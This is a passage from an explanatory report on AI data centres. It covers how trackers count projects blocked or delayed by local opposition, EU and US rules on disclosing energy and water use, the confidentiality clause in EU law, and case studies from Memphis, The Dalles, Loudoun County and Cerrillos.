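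Developers also differ in what they include in the price. The Powhatan campus would have 300 MW of capacity for $3 billion, and the original DC Blox proposal had 50 MW for $500 million. Both come to $10 billion per gigawatt. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of $12 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings and utilities, and far below its $38 billion for a site with its servers, so these two prices probably leave out the computers. At Epoch AI's rates, a tracker could enter the same 300 MW campus as $3.6 billion or $11.4 billion, depending on whether the developer's figure included servers. Industrial Info's average may be low for a similar reason, if it records the cost of construction or of single buildings while others record the cost of a whole campus.

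More Than Just Parks counts by far the most projects, partly because its total has no fixed period and partly because it includes projects paused by moratoria. A moratorium holds up every proposal in its area, including any that nobody had protested against. Heatmap leaves out some of the projects that state moratoria have stalled.

Even trackers with similar definitions can disagree. Heatmap's total for the third quarter of 2026, about $130 billion, is twice Relae's. Heatmap reads filings and local news and also surveys public officials, so it may have found more cancellations. A single project could also account for most of the gap, since proposed campuses can cost as much as the $100 billion one in Utah.

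### How "blocked or delayed" became "blocked"

Several news outlets shortened Data Center Watch's "blocked or delayed" to "blocked" in their headlines. In coverage of the first quarter of 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) used the full phrase in its summary but not in its headline. Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* had "successfully blocked" in its headline, and Ars Technica's *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests* (2026) also left out "or delayed". Both articles gave the full phrase in the text. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) repeated the error for the second quarter.

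The size of the error is uncertain because Data Center Watch's free summary does not split the $130 billion between blocked and delayed projects. Blocked projects made up 28% of the value in the first report, and the same share of $130 billion would be about $36 billion, but the share may well have risen since. Heatmap's figures imply about $130 billion of cancellations in the first half of 2026, two-thirds of the $198 billion that Data Center Watch counted as blocked or delayed in the same period. This ratio is only a rough guide because the two lists may contain different projects.

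Unit errors are easier to spot. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) puts the value of projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million. Relae's total for a single quarter is more than 200 times that, so the figure should presumably be $271 billion.

### Did opposition cause the delay?

Data Center Watch's first report warns that blaming delays only on opposition and political risk "oversimplifies a complex landscape". It lists utility supply, infrastructure, economic incentives and market conditions among the other influences. The evidence that opposition caused a delay varies across the projects it describes. In Warrenton, Virginia, opponents clearly caused the delay to an Amazon data centre, because they sued and a court order stalled it for at least a year. In Culpeper County, planners recommended against a $12 billion project after local opposition, but the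 county board then postponed its decision at the developer's request. The developer might have wanted time to win over residents or had trouble finding a customer.

Even a delay that opponents caused may not change when a data centre opens. Suppose a lawsuit holds up a building permit for one year, but the utility cannot supply power to the site for three. The data centre could still open on the same date as it would have without the lawsuit.

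Many projects are late for reasons other than local opposition. Axios lists power constraints and shortages of grid equipment alongside opposition as reasons for the delays that Sightline Climate found. To measure the effect of opposition, a researcher would need to compare contested projects with similar uncontested ones. If 50 of 100 contested projects were late, and 30 of 100 similar uncontested projects were late, then opposition would explain about 20 of the 50 delays. None of the trackers in the table publishes such a comparison. It would be hard to do well, because the largest campuses probably attract the most opposition and are the hardest to supply with power.

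Projects can also end for financial reasons. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft Hits Pause, CoreWeave Retreats* discusses Microsoft's cancelled leases and its abandonment of some projects as a possible market correction. If residents had been protesting at one of those sites, a tracker could easily have counted the outcome as a victory for them. Data Center Watch also says cuts to tax breaks contributed to the suspension of major projects in Minnesota and South Dakota. Local opponents may have pressed for those cuts, but state lawmakers can have their own reasons for ending a subsidy. Fortune (2026) attributed that quarter's disruptions to both local opposition and "state-level pushback".

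Local opposition may sometimes contribute to a project's withdrawal even when the developer gives another reason. Natelli Investments withdrew its plans for a 250 MW data centre in Wake County, North Carolina, citing changes to zoning rules that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested, signed petitions and spoken at public meetings. Their campaign was at least partly responsible for the withdrawal if it led officials to change the rules, but it may have made little difference if officials were going to change them anyway.

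Relae's count is more convincing on this point because local governments stopped 11 of its 16 projects through refusals or zoning bans. These decisions leave a dated public record, often with reasons. The five withdrawals are weaker evidence because a developer may have undisclosed reasons for leaving, and may find it convenient to blame local opposition or not to mention it.

A refusal is not always final, either. According to TechRadar, developers have begun suing local authorities over bans and restrictions, with some early success. Fortune (2026) reports that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

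### Dollars that nobody would have spent

The value reported for a blocked project is usually the sum its developer announced, but opposition mostly ends projects at an early stage. The Uptime Institute (2026), which certifies data centres, describes cases where developers had not yet invested in any physical infrastructure. Those developers may have lost a tiny fraction of the announced value on land options and lawyers.

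Heatmap's $260 billion is not directly comparable with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies were expected to invest in data centres and AI in 2026. Developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years, and smaller companies proposed some of the projects. Others were speculative and might have failed anyway for lack of a customer or a grid connection.

Some of the investment also moves elsewhere, so one data centre can be counted several times, as with requests for grid connections. If a developer withdraws a $2 billion campus from two counties after protests and builds it in a third, a tracker could correctly record two blocked projects worth $4 billion, even though the developer still spends its planned $2 billion. Both counties did lose the project, so the count is more useful for studying local decisions than for forecasting national construction.

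Adding up the quarters can also count a project twice, because one that is delayed in spring and withdrawn in summer fits the definition in both quarters. Data Center Watch's first report and its total for 2025 also overlap, since both cover January to March 2025. The press list in Data Center Watch (2026), in *Briefing 09/24/2026*, includes a headline about "nearly $200 billion" of projects, which is probably the sum of the $130 billion and $68 billion from the first half of 2026. The true total is lower if any project appears in both figures. Readers need the list of projects, which Data Center Watch sells, to avoid double counting.

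### What the counts show about the trend

The number of projects is a better guide to the trend than their total value, which one huge campus can dominate. Data Center Watch counted 45 blocked or delayed projects in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier, although their total value was 31% lower. Relae's count for the third quarter rose from 7 to 16 in a year. Heatmap found 6 cancellations in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune.

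These trackers all found large increases even though they use different definitions, which is strong evidence that opponents are disrupting more projects. An executive at the property firm JLL also told Fortune that opponents had gone door to door, handed out shirts or put up signs against seven or eight of his recent deals.

The rise has not been steady. Data Center Watch's count fell by 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026. The dollar values it reports vary even more. It counted at least $156 billion for 2025 (the same summary also gives $152 billion), and subtracting the second quarter's roughly $98 billion leaves about $58 billion for the other nine months. In Heatmap's data, by contrast, cancellations in the third quarter of 2026 were worth about as much as those in the first half of the year.

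These counts don't show that a typical proposal has become more likely to fail, because developers are also proposing many more data centres. Heatmap reports that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. Data Center Watch found that 66% of the protested projects it was tracking in the second quarter of 2025 were blocked or delayed. Both rates leave out projects that nobody opposed. Relae's 16 stopped projects equal about 2% of the 844 sites that More Than Just Parks lists as proposed, which gives a very rough sense of the risk across all proposals. That 2% covers only one quarter, and a proposal may face opposition for years.

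The counts also miss projects that developers never propose. Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031 when it had no specific proposal to stop. If developers avoid such places, the number of blocked projects could fall even as opposition has more effect on where they build.

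## What must companies disclose, and who may see it?

Trackers could replace many of their estimates if operators published their meter readings. The European Union already requires operators to report such figures for all but fairly small data centres, and the United States proposed a national survey in November 2026. Neither plans to publish most of the figures for individual sites.

| Rule | Who reports | Who may see the figures for one site |
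|---|---|---|
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive, in force | Data centres with at least 500 kW of IT power | The European Commission and national authorities |
| US Form EIA-872, proposed for 2027 | Data centres with at least 1 MW of IT power | The federal statistics agency |
| US Form EIA-861, reportedly about to change | Electric utilities, on their sales to data centres | Possibly anyone, if a utility has only one data centre |
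| Texas Senate Bill 6, in force | Developers that request 75 MW or more | The utility |

### What operators report in Europe

The EU added data centres to its Energy Efficiency Directive in 2023. The rules apply where the computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts, except at sites that serve only defence or civil protection. Four or five of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks would pass that threshold, so the rules also cover many ordinary data centres that have nothing to do with AI. Each year, the owner or operator must report:

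- the site's name, owner, operator, municipality and opening date
- its floor area and installed power
- how much electricity it used, and how much of that was renewable
- how much water it used
- how much waste heat it supplied to others, for example to warm homes
- how much data it stored and processed.

These reports would provide several figures that outsiders now have to estimate. For instance, the Harvard-led team had to assume a load factor for American hyperscale sites. Anyone could calculate a site's load factor from its annual electricity use and its capacity.

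### How the confidentiality clause entered the law

The directive requires operators to make this information public, except where the law protects trade secrets or confidentiality. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then adopted more detailed rules in a "delegated regulation" in March 2024. Article 5 of that regulation requires the Commission and national governments to "keep confidential all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres".

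Article 5 also classes all this information as affecting operators' commercial interests, which makes it much harder to obtain through a freedom of information request. Officials may refuse such requests on commercial grounds, but they would normally consider the particular document and the public interest in it first. Article 5 gives them a reason to refuse any request about an individual site.

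In *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, Schmidt and Joyner (2026) of Investigate Europe, a team of journalists from several countries, traced the clause to the technology industry. The Commission's first draft, from December 2023, provided for publication "in aggregated form". In early 2024, Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, proposed identical articles that would make all information on individual sites confidential. The Commission added their article almost word for word. In early 2025, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they had to keep the information secret.

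The Commission declined to reply on the record, but it told the journalists that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An unnamed official said it had analysed the comments it received and adopted a text that reflected them. The first draft partly supports this account, because it already limited publication to totals. But publishing only totals would still have let residents request the figures for a nearby site, which Article 5 largely prevents. The matching text is strong evidence that the companies supplied the wording, though the Commission might have written a similar clause without them.

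Microsoft told Investigate Europe that it supports greater transparency and is taking steps to be more open while protecting confidential business information. DigitalEurope did not respond.

### Does the clause break the law?

Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that Article 5 could violate EU transparency rules. In particular, it may conflict with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information held by governments. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, considers the clause a clear violation.

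The convention allows governments to protect commercial information, so operators could win a dispute over a particular figure. But governments must interpret that exception narrowly and weigh it against the public interest. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, argues that officials should therefore decide case by case. Her argument is the strongest objection to Article 5, which treats a site's floor area and its electricity use as equally secret.

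The convention gives the public stronger rights to information about emissions than to other environmental information. Exhaust from diesel generators clearly counts as emissions, while electricity and water use less clearly do. A court could therefore strike down the general ban on disclosure and still let operators withhold some figures. The scholars' opinions carry weight but are not legally binding.

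### Has confidentiality led operators to report?

People close to the Commission told Investigate Europe that the Commission fears operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site. Even though these figures are kept confidential, only about 770 data centres had reported by April 2026, or 36% of those that should have. The Commission considers only 80% of the reported data accurate and reliable.

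The Commission may still be right, since reporting might have been even lower without Article 5. But secrecy alone has not been enough to get most operators to comply. Since reporting is compulsory, fines would be a more direct remedy.

The missing reports also make the published totals less useful. An analyst could multiply the reported consumption by 2.8 to account for the 64% of sites that didn't report, but only if those sites are about the same size, on average, as the ones that did. If large companies with compliance departments are more likely to report, the estimate would be too high. Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam who has estimated AI's environmental footprint, told Investigate Europe that public information is extremely limited.

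On 19 May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to delete the clause. *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026) reports that the Commission was then revising the regulation and had signalled that it would keep the clause largely intact.

The Commission plans to publish sustainability scores for individual data centres, based on a handful of indicators. These could help customers choose an efficient operator, but neighbours may learn little from them about a site's total electricity use. A data centre with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.2 would score better for efficiency than one with 1 MW and a PUE of 1.5, although it would use 80 times as much electricity if both ran at the same percentage of capacity.

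### From voluntary pilots to a national survey in the United States

The United States has no standard federal rules for reporting data centres' energy use, so operators can choose what they disclose to the public, lawmakers and utilities, as *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* points out. The paper is by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants the government to collect more data.

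The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics agency, began three pilot studies on 25 March 2026. It identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC, and asked each about the energy use of at least one site (EIA, 2026). It surveyed companies in Texas and Washington state online and interviewed those in and around the capital in person.

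Companies could refuse to take part in the pilots because EIA ran them under an existing approval for testing questionnaires, which required responses to be voluntary. A new federal survey has to go through a separate process that takes months, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Voluntary surveys can draw few responses. Only 9 of 50 facilities answered EIA's earlier pilot.

In their letter asking EIA for compulsory reports, Senators Warren and Hawley argued that a 1974 law already lets the agency demand data from facilities that use a lot of energy (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026). Besides the costs and consumption figures discussed earlier, they also wanted to know how AI servers' energy use compares with that of ordinary cloud computing, and how far large users can reduce demand when the grid is short of power.

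EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on 9 April that the agency first needed to learn which questions would produce good data. In the letter, EIA (2026) promised a second round of pilots in at least three more states by the end of September, followed by work on a compulsory survey. Topics in the pilot questions included PUE, cooling systems and power generated behind the meter. EIA asked each site only some of the questions to reduce the work involved.

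On 27 November, EIA proposed the national survey in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that Form EIA-872 would go to data centres designed for at least 1 MW of IT power, and that EIA expects 1,400 responses a year. The first survey, in 2027, would cover 2026. The public can comment until 26 January 2027, and the form still needs approval from the White House budget office.

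EIA estimates that filling in the forms would take 12,200 hours in total and cost about $1.16 million, or nearly nine hours and $830 per response. Even a 1 MW AI data centre would cost about $38 million to build, based on Epoch AI's estimate, so the paperwork is not a serious burden.

The notice leaves open whether companies would have to respond, although TechRepublic's *US Moves Toward Mandatory Data Center Energy Reporting as EIA Pilot Expands* had described the planned survey as compulsory. Whether responses are required could greatly affect the quality of the results. If companies responded at the same rate as in EIA's earlier pilot, EIA would receive only about 250 of the 1,400 forms, and those might come from the operators with the most efficient sites.

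### Why the public would not see the survey answers

EIA would publish only combined figures. It plans to collect the answers under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018, which makes it a crime for officials to reveal an identifiable answer without permission. The law also restricts the answers to statistical uses, so a state regulator could not obtain a site's form and use it to set that company's electricity price.

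Even a state total can reveal one company's electricity use. Suppose two operators own all the large data centres in a state, and EIA publishes a total of 5 TWh. An operator that used 3 TWh can work out that its rival used 2 TWh. Statistical agencies commonly withhold totals of this kind. EIA proposes to produce national statistics, which could settle much of the disagreement over US consumption but would not help someone studying one county.

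EIA publishes the name, location, fuel use and output of individual power plants, but withholds some sensitive items, such as what certain plants pay for fuel. A resident can look up how much electricity a local gas plant generates but not how much the data centre next door consumes. Like data centres, power plants compete with each other and need protection from attack, so neither concern seems to require complete secrecy.

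### The December 2026 act and the reported register

Congress has also acted on data centre reporting. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026 (EconoTimes, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*, 2026). The act is mainly meant to speed up approvals for energy and infrastructure projects (Blum, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy*, 2026). It also requires data centres to pay the transmission costs that regulators assign to them.

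Before Congress passed the act, Senator Martin Heinrich, one of its sponsors, issued a fact sheet about it. According to the fact sheet, as cited in *What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026), utilities must separately report the electricity they sell to data centres. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), adds that EIA must change Form EIA-861 to include data centres. The two accounts are consistent, so the change is probably real, but it is less certain how much detail utilities will have to report on the new form.

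Form EIA-861 could be more useful to local researchers than the proposed survey. Utilities already use it to report their sales, revenue and number of customers for each broad class, and EIA publishes the results for each utility. If data centres became another class, outsiders could calculate the average price they pay. For example, a utility might report selling 735,840 MWh to data centres for $44 million:

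- $44,000,000 ÷ 735,840 MWh = about $60 per MWh, or **6 cents per kilowatt-hour**

Households might pay 16 cents, but their higher price would not prove they were subsidising the data centres, because data centres can cost less to serve. If the utility served only one data centre, the utility's entry would also reveal how much electricity that site used, unless EIA withheld the figure.

Sales figures also leave out electricity that a site generates for itself. The Vantage data centre in Virginia that has run entirely on its own turbines would show little or no consumption on a utility's form. Form EIA-872 would go to the data centre itself, so it could include that electricity if EIA keeps the questions about behind-the-meter power that it used in its pilots.

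According to the same Taiwanese report, from 商傳媒, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity markets, has approved a plan for utilities to keep a register of users of 50 MW or more. The report links the rule to the PJM grid, so the register is probably regional rather than national. Nothing in the report suggests that the public could consult it.

Grid engineers want such a list for their own reasons. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Northern Virginia caused data centres to disconnect about 1,500 MW of demand almost at once, and engineers had to correct the sudden surplus of power. In May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the grid's reliability, issued its rarest level of alert because of the way data centres draw power, according to *Information Is Power* (Maksimov, 2026), a report for ARI.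 NERC has since proposed reliability standards for large data centres. Engineers need to know how a site's equipment reacts to a fault, but this information is of little use to residents and could be sensitive if published.

### State disclosure rules

Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires some disclosure before a data centre opens. A developer requesting 75 MW or more must pay for a study and tell the utility whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere that could lead it to change, delay or drop this one. This should help utilities identify duplicate requests. Residents would also benefit from knowing that a project may go elsewhere, but the developer does not have to tell them.

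Other states have considered rules on water. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) lists bills as they stood in mid-March. California's AB 2619 would require an operator to estimate its water use before applying for a business licence and give the figures to its water supplier under penalty of perjury. The estimate would cover the busiest day, the busiest month and an average year. Colorado's SB 26-102 would require annual reports from 2028, including peak daily demand.

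Daily water use can peak far above what an annual total suggests. A site that uses 365 million litres a year averages one million litres a day. If it evaporates water only on the 100 hottest days, it will need an average of 3.65 million litres on each of those days.

An earlier California bill would also have required operators to give their water suppliers an estimate of water use. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, saying he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules without understanding the effect on businesses and their customers. That concern is reasonable for detailed operating data, but less so for a basic estimate, which the supplier needs before it can promise to serve the site.

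### Non-disclosure agreements with local officials

Even where the law requires disclosure, it may come after the most important negotiations. A developer often asks the mayor, other local officials and the utility to sign a non-disclosure agreement before it reveals who will use the site. Those who sign promise to keep the company's name and plans secret while they discuss land, power, water and tax breaks. The developer may also apply for permits through a new company whose name residents won't recognise.

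Companies can have legitimate reasons for this secrecy. A developer may need adjoining plots from ten landowners. If the landowners learn that the buyer is Google, the last to sell can demand far more than the land is worth, because the other nine plots may be useless without it. A company may also study sites in five counties and build in only one. Early publicity could alarm residents in the other four about a project that was never likely to be built there.

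These reasons weaken as a project advances. Once the developer has bought the land or signed options on it, other owners can no longer hold out for a higher price. Once the developer applies for rezoning, residents have good reason to take the proposal seriously. If the agreement is still in force then, it mainly prevents residents from checking what officials have heard. In Bessemer, Alabama, for example, neighbours struggled to learn about a huge proposed campus.

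Secrecy can also weaken the officials' negotiating position. They may be unable to show a developer's water estimate to an outside engineer, or to ask a neighbouring county what tax break it has offered. The developer may be negotiating with both counties and know both offers.

A nondisclosure agreement between a company and local officials normally cannot override a state's public records law. But these laws usually exempt trade secrets, and some exempt negotiations over economic development. The agreement may also require officials to warn the company when someone requests records, which gives it time to object or go to court. Some local governments have fought disclosure themselves, as The Dalles, Oregon, did over Google's water use.

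States could limit these agreements without banning them. For example, an agreement could expire when the developer files its first planning application or asks for public money. The developer could still buy land and compare sites in private, and residents would have the main facts before the public hearing.

### What could competitors learn?

Operators' commercial objection is strongest for figures that show how busy their machines are. Take the 100 MW site from the earlier worked example, which can draw 120 MW in total, or 1,051,200 MWh over a full year. Suppose that its operator had to publish its consumption for two years:

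- First year: 735,840 MWh ÷ 1,051,200 MWh = 70% load
- Second year: 525,600 MWh ÷ 1,051,200 MWh = 50% load

A competitor might conclude that the operator had lost a customer and offer the operator's remaining customers a better deal. The operator might instead have been replacing old chips, but the competitor would still have learned something it could not see from outside. The price a company pays for electricity is also sensitive, because the next utility it negotiates with could refuse to charge less.

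The objection is much weaker for location, capacity and cooling type. Competitors can already buy estimates from firms such as SemiAnalysis or photograph the site, so keeping these facts out of public databases mostly affects people who cannot afford to do either. Crusoe volunteered its capacity and chip numbers at Abilene, so at least one developer does not consider those figures too sensitive to release.

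Operators may also fear misleading comparisons. A site that uses evaporative cooling could use more water but less electricity than its neighbour, and a campaigner might quote only the water figure. Publishing both figures, with clear definitions, would address this better than withholding them.

### Could published data help an attacker?

People have planned and carried out attacks on data centres. In April 2021, the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who had tried to buy explosives to blow up an Amazon data centre in Ashburn, Virginia. He had drawn a map of the site with routes in and out. A judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike nearby damaged another in Bahrain, according to Amazon.

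Withholding annual electricity or water figures would probably have done little to prevent either plan. Pendley needed to know where the building was and how to get in, while a country with drones can obtain its own satellite images. Large data centres are also hard to hide, and Epoch AI has found street addresses for most of those in its database.

A detailed public database could still help an attacker choose a target. Many data centres look alike from the road, but a database may rank them by computing capacity and name the AI company that uses each one. Publishers should take this risk seriously, even though these details also help the public understand who controls computing power.

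Some details would help an attacker far more than a resident, such as the layout of electrical equipment, the routes of communication cables and the times guards change shifts. FERC already makes a similar distinction for energy infrastructure. It can withhold engineering details that would help someone plan an attack, but its definition of protected information does not cover material that merely gives a facility's general location.

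### Delayed and banded figures

Governments could reduce the commercial risk by publishing some figures later or less precisely. With *banded* publication, an agency gives a range instead of an exact number. If the example site appeared in a band of 500,000 to 1,000,000 MWh a year, its load could be anywhere between 48% and 95%. Competitors would learn little about how busy the site was, but residents would know it used at least as much electricity as 47,000 average American households.

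Adding up bands gives an imprecise total. Twenty sites in a band of 0.5 to 1 TWh could use between 10 and 20 TWh altogether, so the agency would also need to publish an exact total. A band can also be too wide for a water supplier with little water to spare, though the operator could give the supplier the exact figure privately.

Delayed publication would suit data from sites that are already running. If an agency published a site's exact consumption two years late, competitors would learn in 2028 how busy the site had been in 2026, and its customers and chips might have changed by then. Researchers could still use the figures to check their models, and regulators could see whether the developer's original forecast was realistic.

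If the figures were published after a delay, residents would see them only after the council had voted, and perhaps after the developer had finished building. Before the vote, residents need the developer's own estimates, which reveal nothing about how busy an operating site is.

| Information | Main reason for secrecy | How an agency could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Location, owner and maximum power | Competition for land | Exact figures, from the first planning application |
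| Expected water use on the busiest day | Fear of misleading comparisons | Exact estimate, before the vote |
| Actual electricity use over a year | Shows how busy the machines are | A band each year, and the exact figure two years later |
| Electricity price | Negotiations with other utilities | An average for several sites, where possible |
| Layout of power and security equipment | Physical attack | No publication |

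An operator might have good reason to keep more secret at some sites, such as one that serves the military. It could apply for an exemption and justify it, as an American factory must to withhold a chemical's name from its public report on toxic releases. Article 5, by contrast, does not require European operators to explain why publishing any particular figure would harm them.

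## Have published data changed local decisions?

Residents who cannot get an operator's own figures can now consult several public maps, and campaigners sometimes gather evidence from the air. Google probably redesigned a data centre in Chile partly because of published figures. More often, officials had already decided by the time the figures came out, or opponents were already campaigning for other reasons.

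### What can a resident find out about a proposed site?

A resident who selects a proposed data centre on Civitar gets a briefing that rates the level of concern, from low to high, in eight categories: water, groundwater, air, noise, heat, vegetation, biodiversity and environmental justice. Civitar uses AI to gather and organise the public records, and its software rejects any briefing that contains a number without a source.

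Civitar's sources include US government agencies, satellite programmes and wildlife databases, which provide quite different kinds of evidence:

| Subject | Typical evidence | Record or model? |
|---|---|---|
| Location, operator, status | Planning filings, announcements, news reports | A record of what somebody reported |
| Groundwater | Readings from monitoring wells | Measured, though perhaps some distance from the site |
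| Heat and vegetation | Satellite readings | Measured from orbit, then converted by a formula |
| Wildlife | Reported sightings | Recorded, but only where people looked |
| Neighbours' income | Census surveys | Estimated from a sample |
| Noise from a future building | Assumed equipment, and distance | Modelled |

Nobody can measure a data centre's noise before it is built. Over open ground, the sound from a small source falls by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. If the chillers produce 65 decibels at 100 metres, a house 800 metres away would receive about 47. If the developer then installs equipment 10 decibels louder, the house would receive about 57, and a resident could not have learned that from any public record.

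The rule about sources prevents invented numbers but not irrelevant ones. A genuine well reading, for example, does not show how much water the data centre will use. For sites with a known construction history, Civitar compares heat, vegetation and groundwater before and after building. This comparison is useful, but a drought in the same years could produce the same change, and the comparison can't yet be made for a proposed site.

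A council has to get much of what it most needs to know from the developer. The National League of Cities' *Key Questions for Considering a Data Center in Your Community* (2026) suggests asking whether one technology company or several tenants will use the building, how much noise it will add, and whether there is a community benefits agreement, in which the developer makes binding promises to local people, for example about money or noise.

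A resident should check more than one map because coverage varies. Civitar has 297 proposed data centres, while More Than Just Parks has 844 and gives the distance from each site to the nearest protected land. It measures to the boundary of the park or forest rather than its centre, which can change the distance by many kilometres. The distance does not show whether the data centre would harm that land.

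The University of Virginia's tracker lets users view each facility's status, capacity, power, water and local opposition. It also groups facilities into 50-kilometre hexagons and compares Virginia's 133 counties and independent cities, according to *New U.S. Data Center Ecosystem Tracker Brings AI Infrastructure Into View* (Cole, 2026). These groupings help users compare regions but can hide conditions in a particular neighbourhood. *AI Infrastructure Impact Viz*, which uses data from the campaign group FracTracker, reports that counties with data centres have an average median income of $79,771, compared with $66,062 nationally. Yet Boxtown, the neighbourhood closest to the first Colossus site in Memphis, is in a ZIP code with a median household income of $36,000, according to E&E News' *‘How come I can’t breathe?’*.

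Some maps show where data centres could be built, whether or not any developer has shown interest. NCRC's *Mapping Hyperscale Harm* shades rural low-income areas by how well their electricity grid and internet connections would suit an AI data centre.

A single entry can mix observations, company claims and guesses about motive. For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's researchers saw finished batteries and connected gas turbines in satellite images. They took the number of working chips, 110,000, from a statement by Elon Musk. They also suggested that the company had put the turbines across the state border in Mississippi "possibly to obtain faster regulatory approval", as TechSpot reports.

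### Memphis: counting turbines from the air

Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened the first Colossus data centre in South Memphis in 2024 and ran it partly on gas turbines. In spring 2025, campaigners on a flight organised by the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) photographed 35 turbines there, although xAI had applied for a permit for only 15. The mayor, Paul Young, responded that xAI had told him only 15 were operating. Days later, a second SELC flight, with a thermal camera, found 33 of the 35 turbines giving off significant heat, according to SELC's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* (2025).

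The thermal images were strong evidence against the figure the mayor had relayed, because a turbine in storage would be cold. They could not show how much each turbine polluted or how often it ran. SELC therefore relied on further assumptions when it said that xAI was probably the city's largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides, which form smog.

xAI's defence did not depend on the number of turbines. In a webinar quoted by Willison (2025), a speaker presenting the company's position said that temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days without a permit. The campaigners wanted the county health department to shut the turbines down, fine the company $25,000 a day and reject its application, according to Capacity Media's *Musk's xAI data centre allegedly running illegal gas turbines*. Nearly everyone who spoke at a two-hour public hearing in April opposed the permit.

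In July, the county approved the 15 turbines xAI had requested. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that a thermal image from 1 July still showed 24 turbines on the site. The permit required xAI to record every start-up and shutdown of the turbines it covered, so officials would have their own figures.

By October only 12 turbines were left. The campaign may have led to the earlier removal of some of the others, but the site's new substation would have made many of them unnecessary anyway. The images clearly gave the public new information, but there is little sign that they changed the county's decision.

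The dispute then moved to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI had parked 27 turbines to power Colossus 2. On 15 January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeated that such turbines need permits before they run. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that nearly two weeks later, the news organisation's thermal drone filmed 15 turbines running without permits. Its reporters also obtained public records showing that 18 of the 27 had operated since at least November.

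Mississippi's environment department said the turbines were portable and therefore temporarily exempt under state law. It did not deny that they were running. Better images would not have helped, because the two sides disagreed about the law.

The civil rights organisation NAACP took that question to court, and the federal government tried to block its case. On 30 October 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss it. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), she found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan. Ireland's *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judge also found that the NAACP had the right to sue. She has not yet decided whether the company broke the law. If the case goes to trial, the NAACP will have to prove that particular turbines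 ran without permits, and dated thermal images could be more useful there than they were at the Memphis hearing.

### The Dalles: figures that came after the vote

Google has run data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, since 2006. In 2021, while Google was planning to build more, The Oregonian newspaper asked the city how much water the existing ones used. The city refused to say, calling the figure a trade secret. When the county's district attorney ordered it to release the records, the city sued the newspaper, and Google paid for the city's lawyers.

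In November 2021, while the case was still in court, the city council approved an agreement under which Google would pay about $28.5 million to improve the water system. The city settled with the newspaper in December 2022 and released the records. They showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons (1.3 billion litres) in 2021. That was 29% of all the water used in the city and nearly three times what Google had used there in 2017.

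Residents would have wanted that percentage before the council voted, but they got it 13 months later. City officials already had access to the water bills and may have negotiated just as well without publication. The dispute probably affected disclosure more than it affected the building. Google now publishes annual water use for individual data centres, although people outside The Dalles were also asking for it.

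### Loudoun County: figures that favour building

Public data can also help developers. Loudoun County, Virginia, has the largest concentration of data centres in the world and publishes figures on the tax they pay. County officials estimate that data centres bring in about $26 in tax for every $1 of county services they use. The county has used some of the revenue to lower the tax rate on homes, which gives supervisors a strong reason to approve new projects.

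Loudoun's supervisors approved data centres for years. In March 2025, they ended automatic approval in areas already zoned for data centres, so new projects now need a public hearing and a vote. They acted on residents' concerns about noise, power lines and land, despite the revenue figures.

Tax revenue from data centres would probably have influenced Loudoun's supervisors even if the county had never published the figures, since they see that revenue in the budget every year. Publication may matter more elsewhere, when developers cite Loudoun as an example. Other towns would need to check their own tax rules before relying on that example, because Loudoun taxes the computers as well as the buildings. A town that exempts the computers could get far less from an identical data centre.

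### Cerrillos, Chile: a number in a planning file

Chile requires developers of many large projects to file an environmental assessment that anyone can read. In its assessment for a $200 million data centre in Cerrillos, part of Santiago, Google stated that the site would need 169 litres of water a second. The local group Mosacat found the figure in 2019 and built a campaign around it, during a drought that had lasted about a decade.

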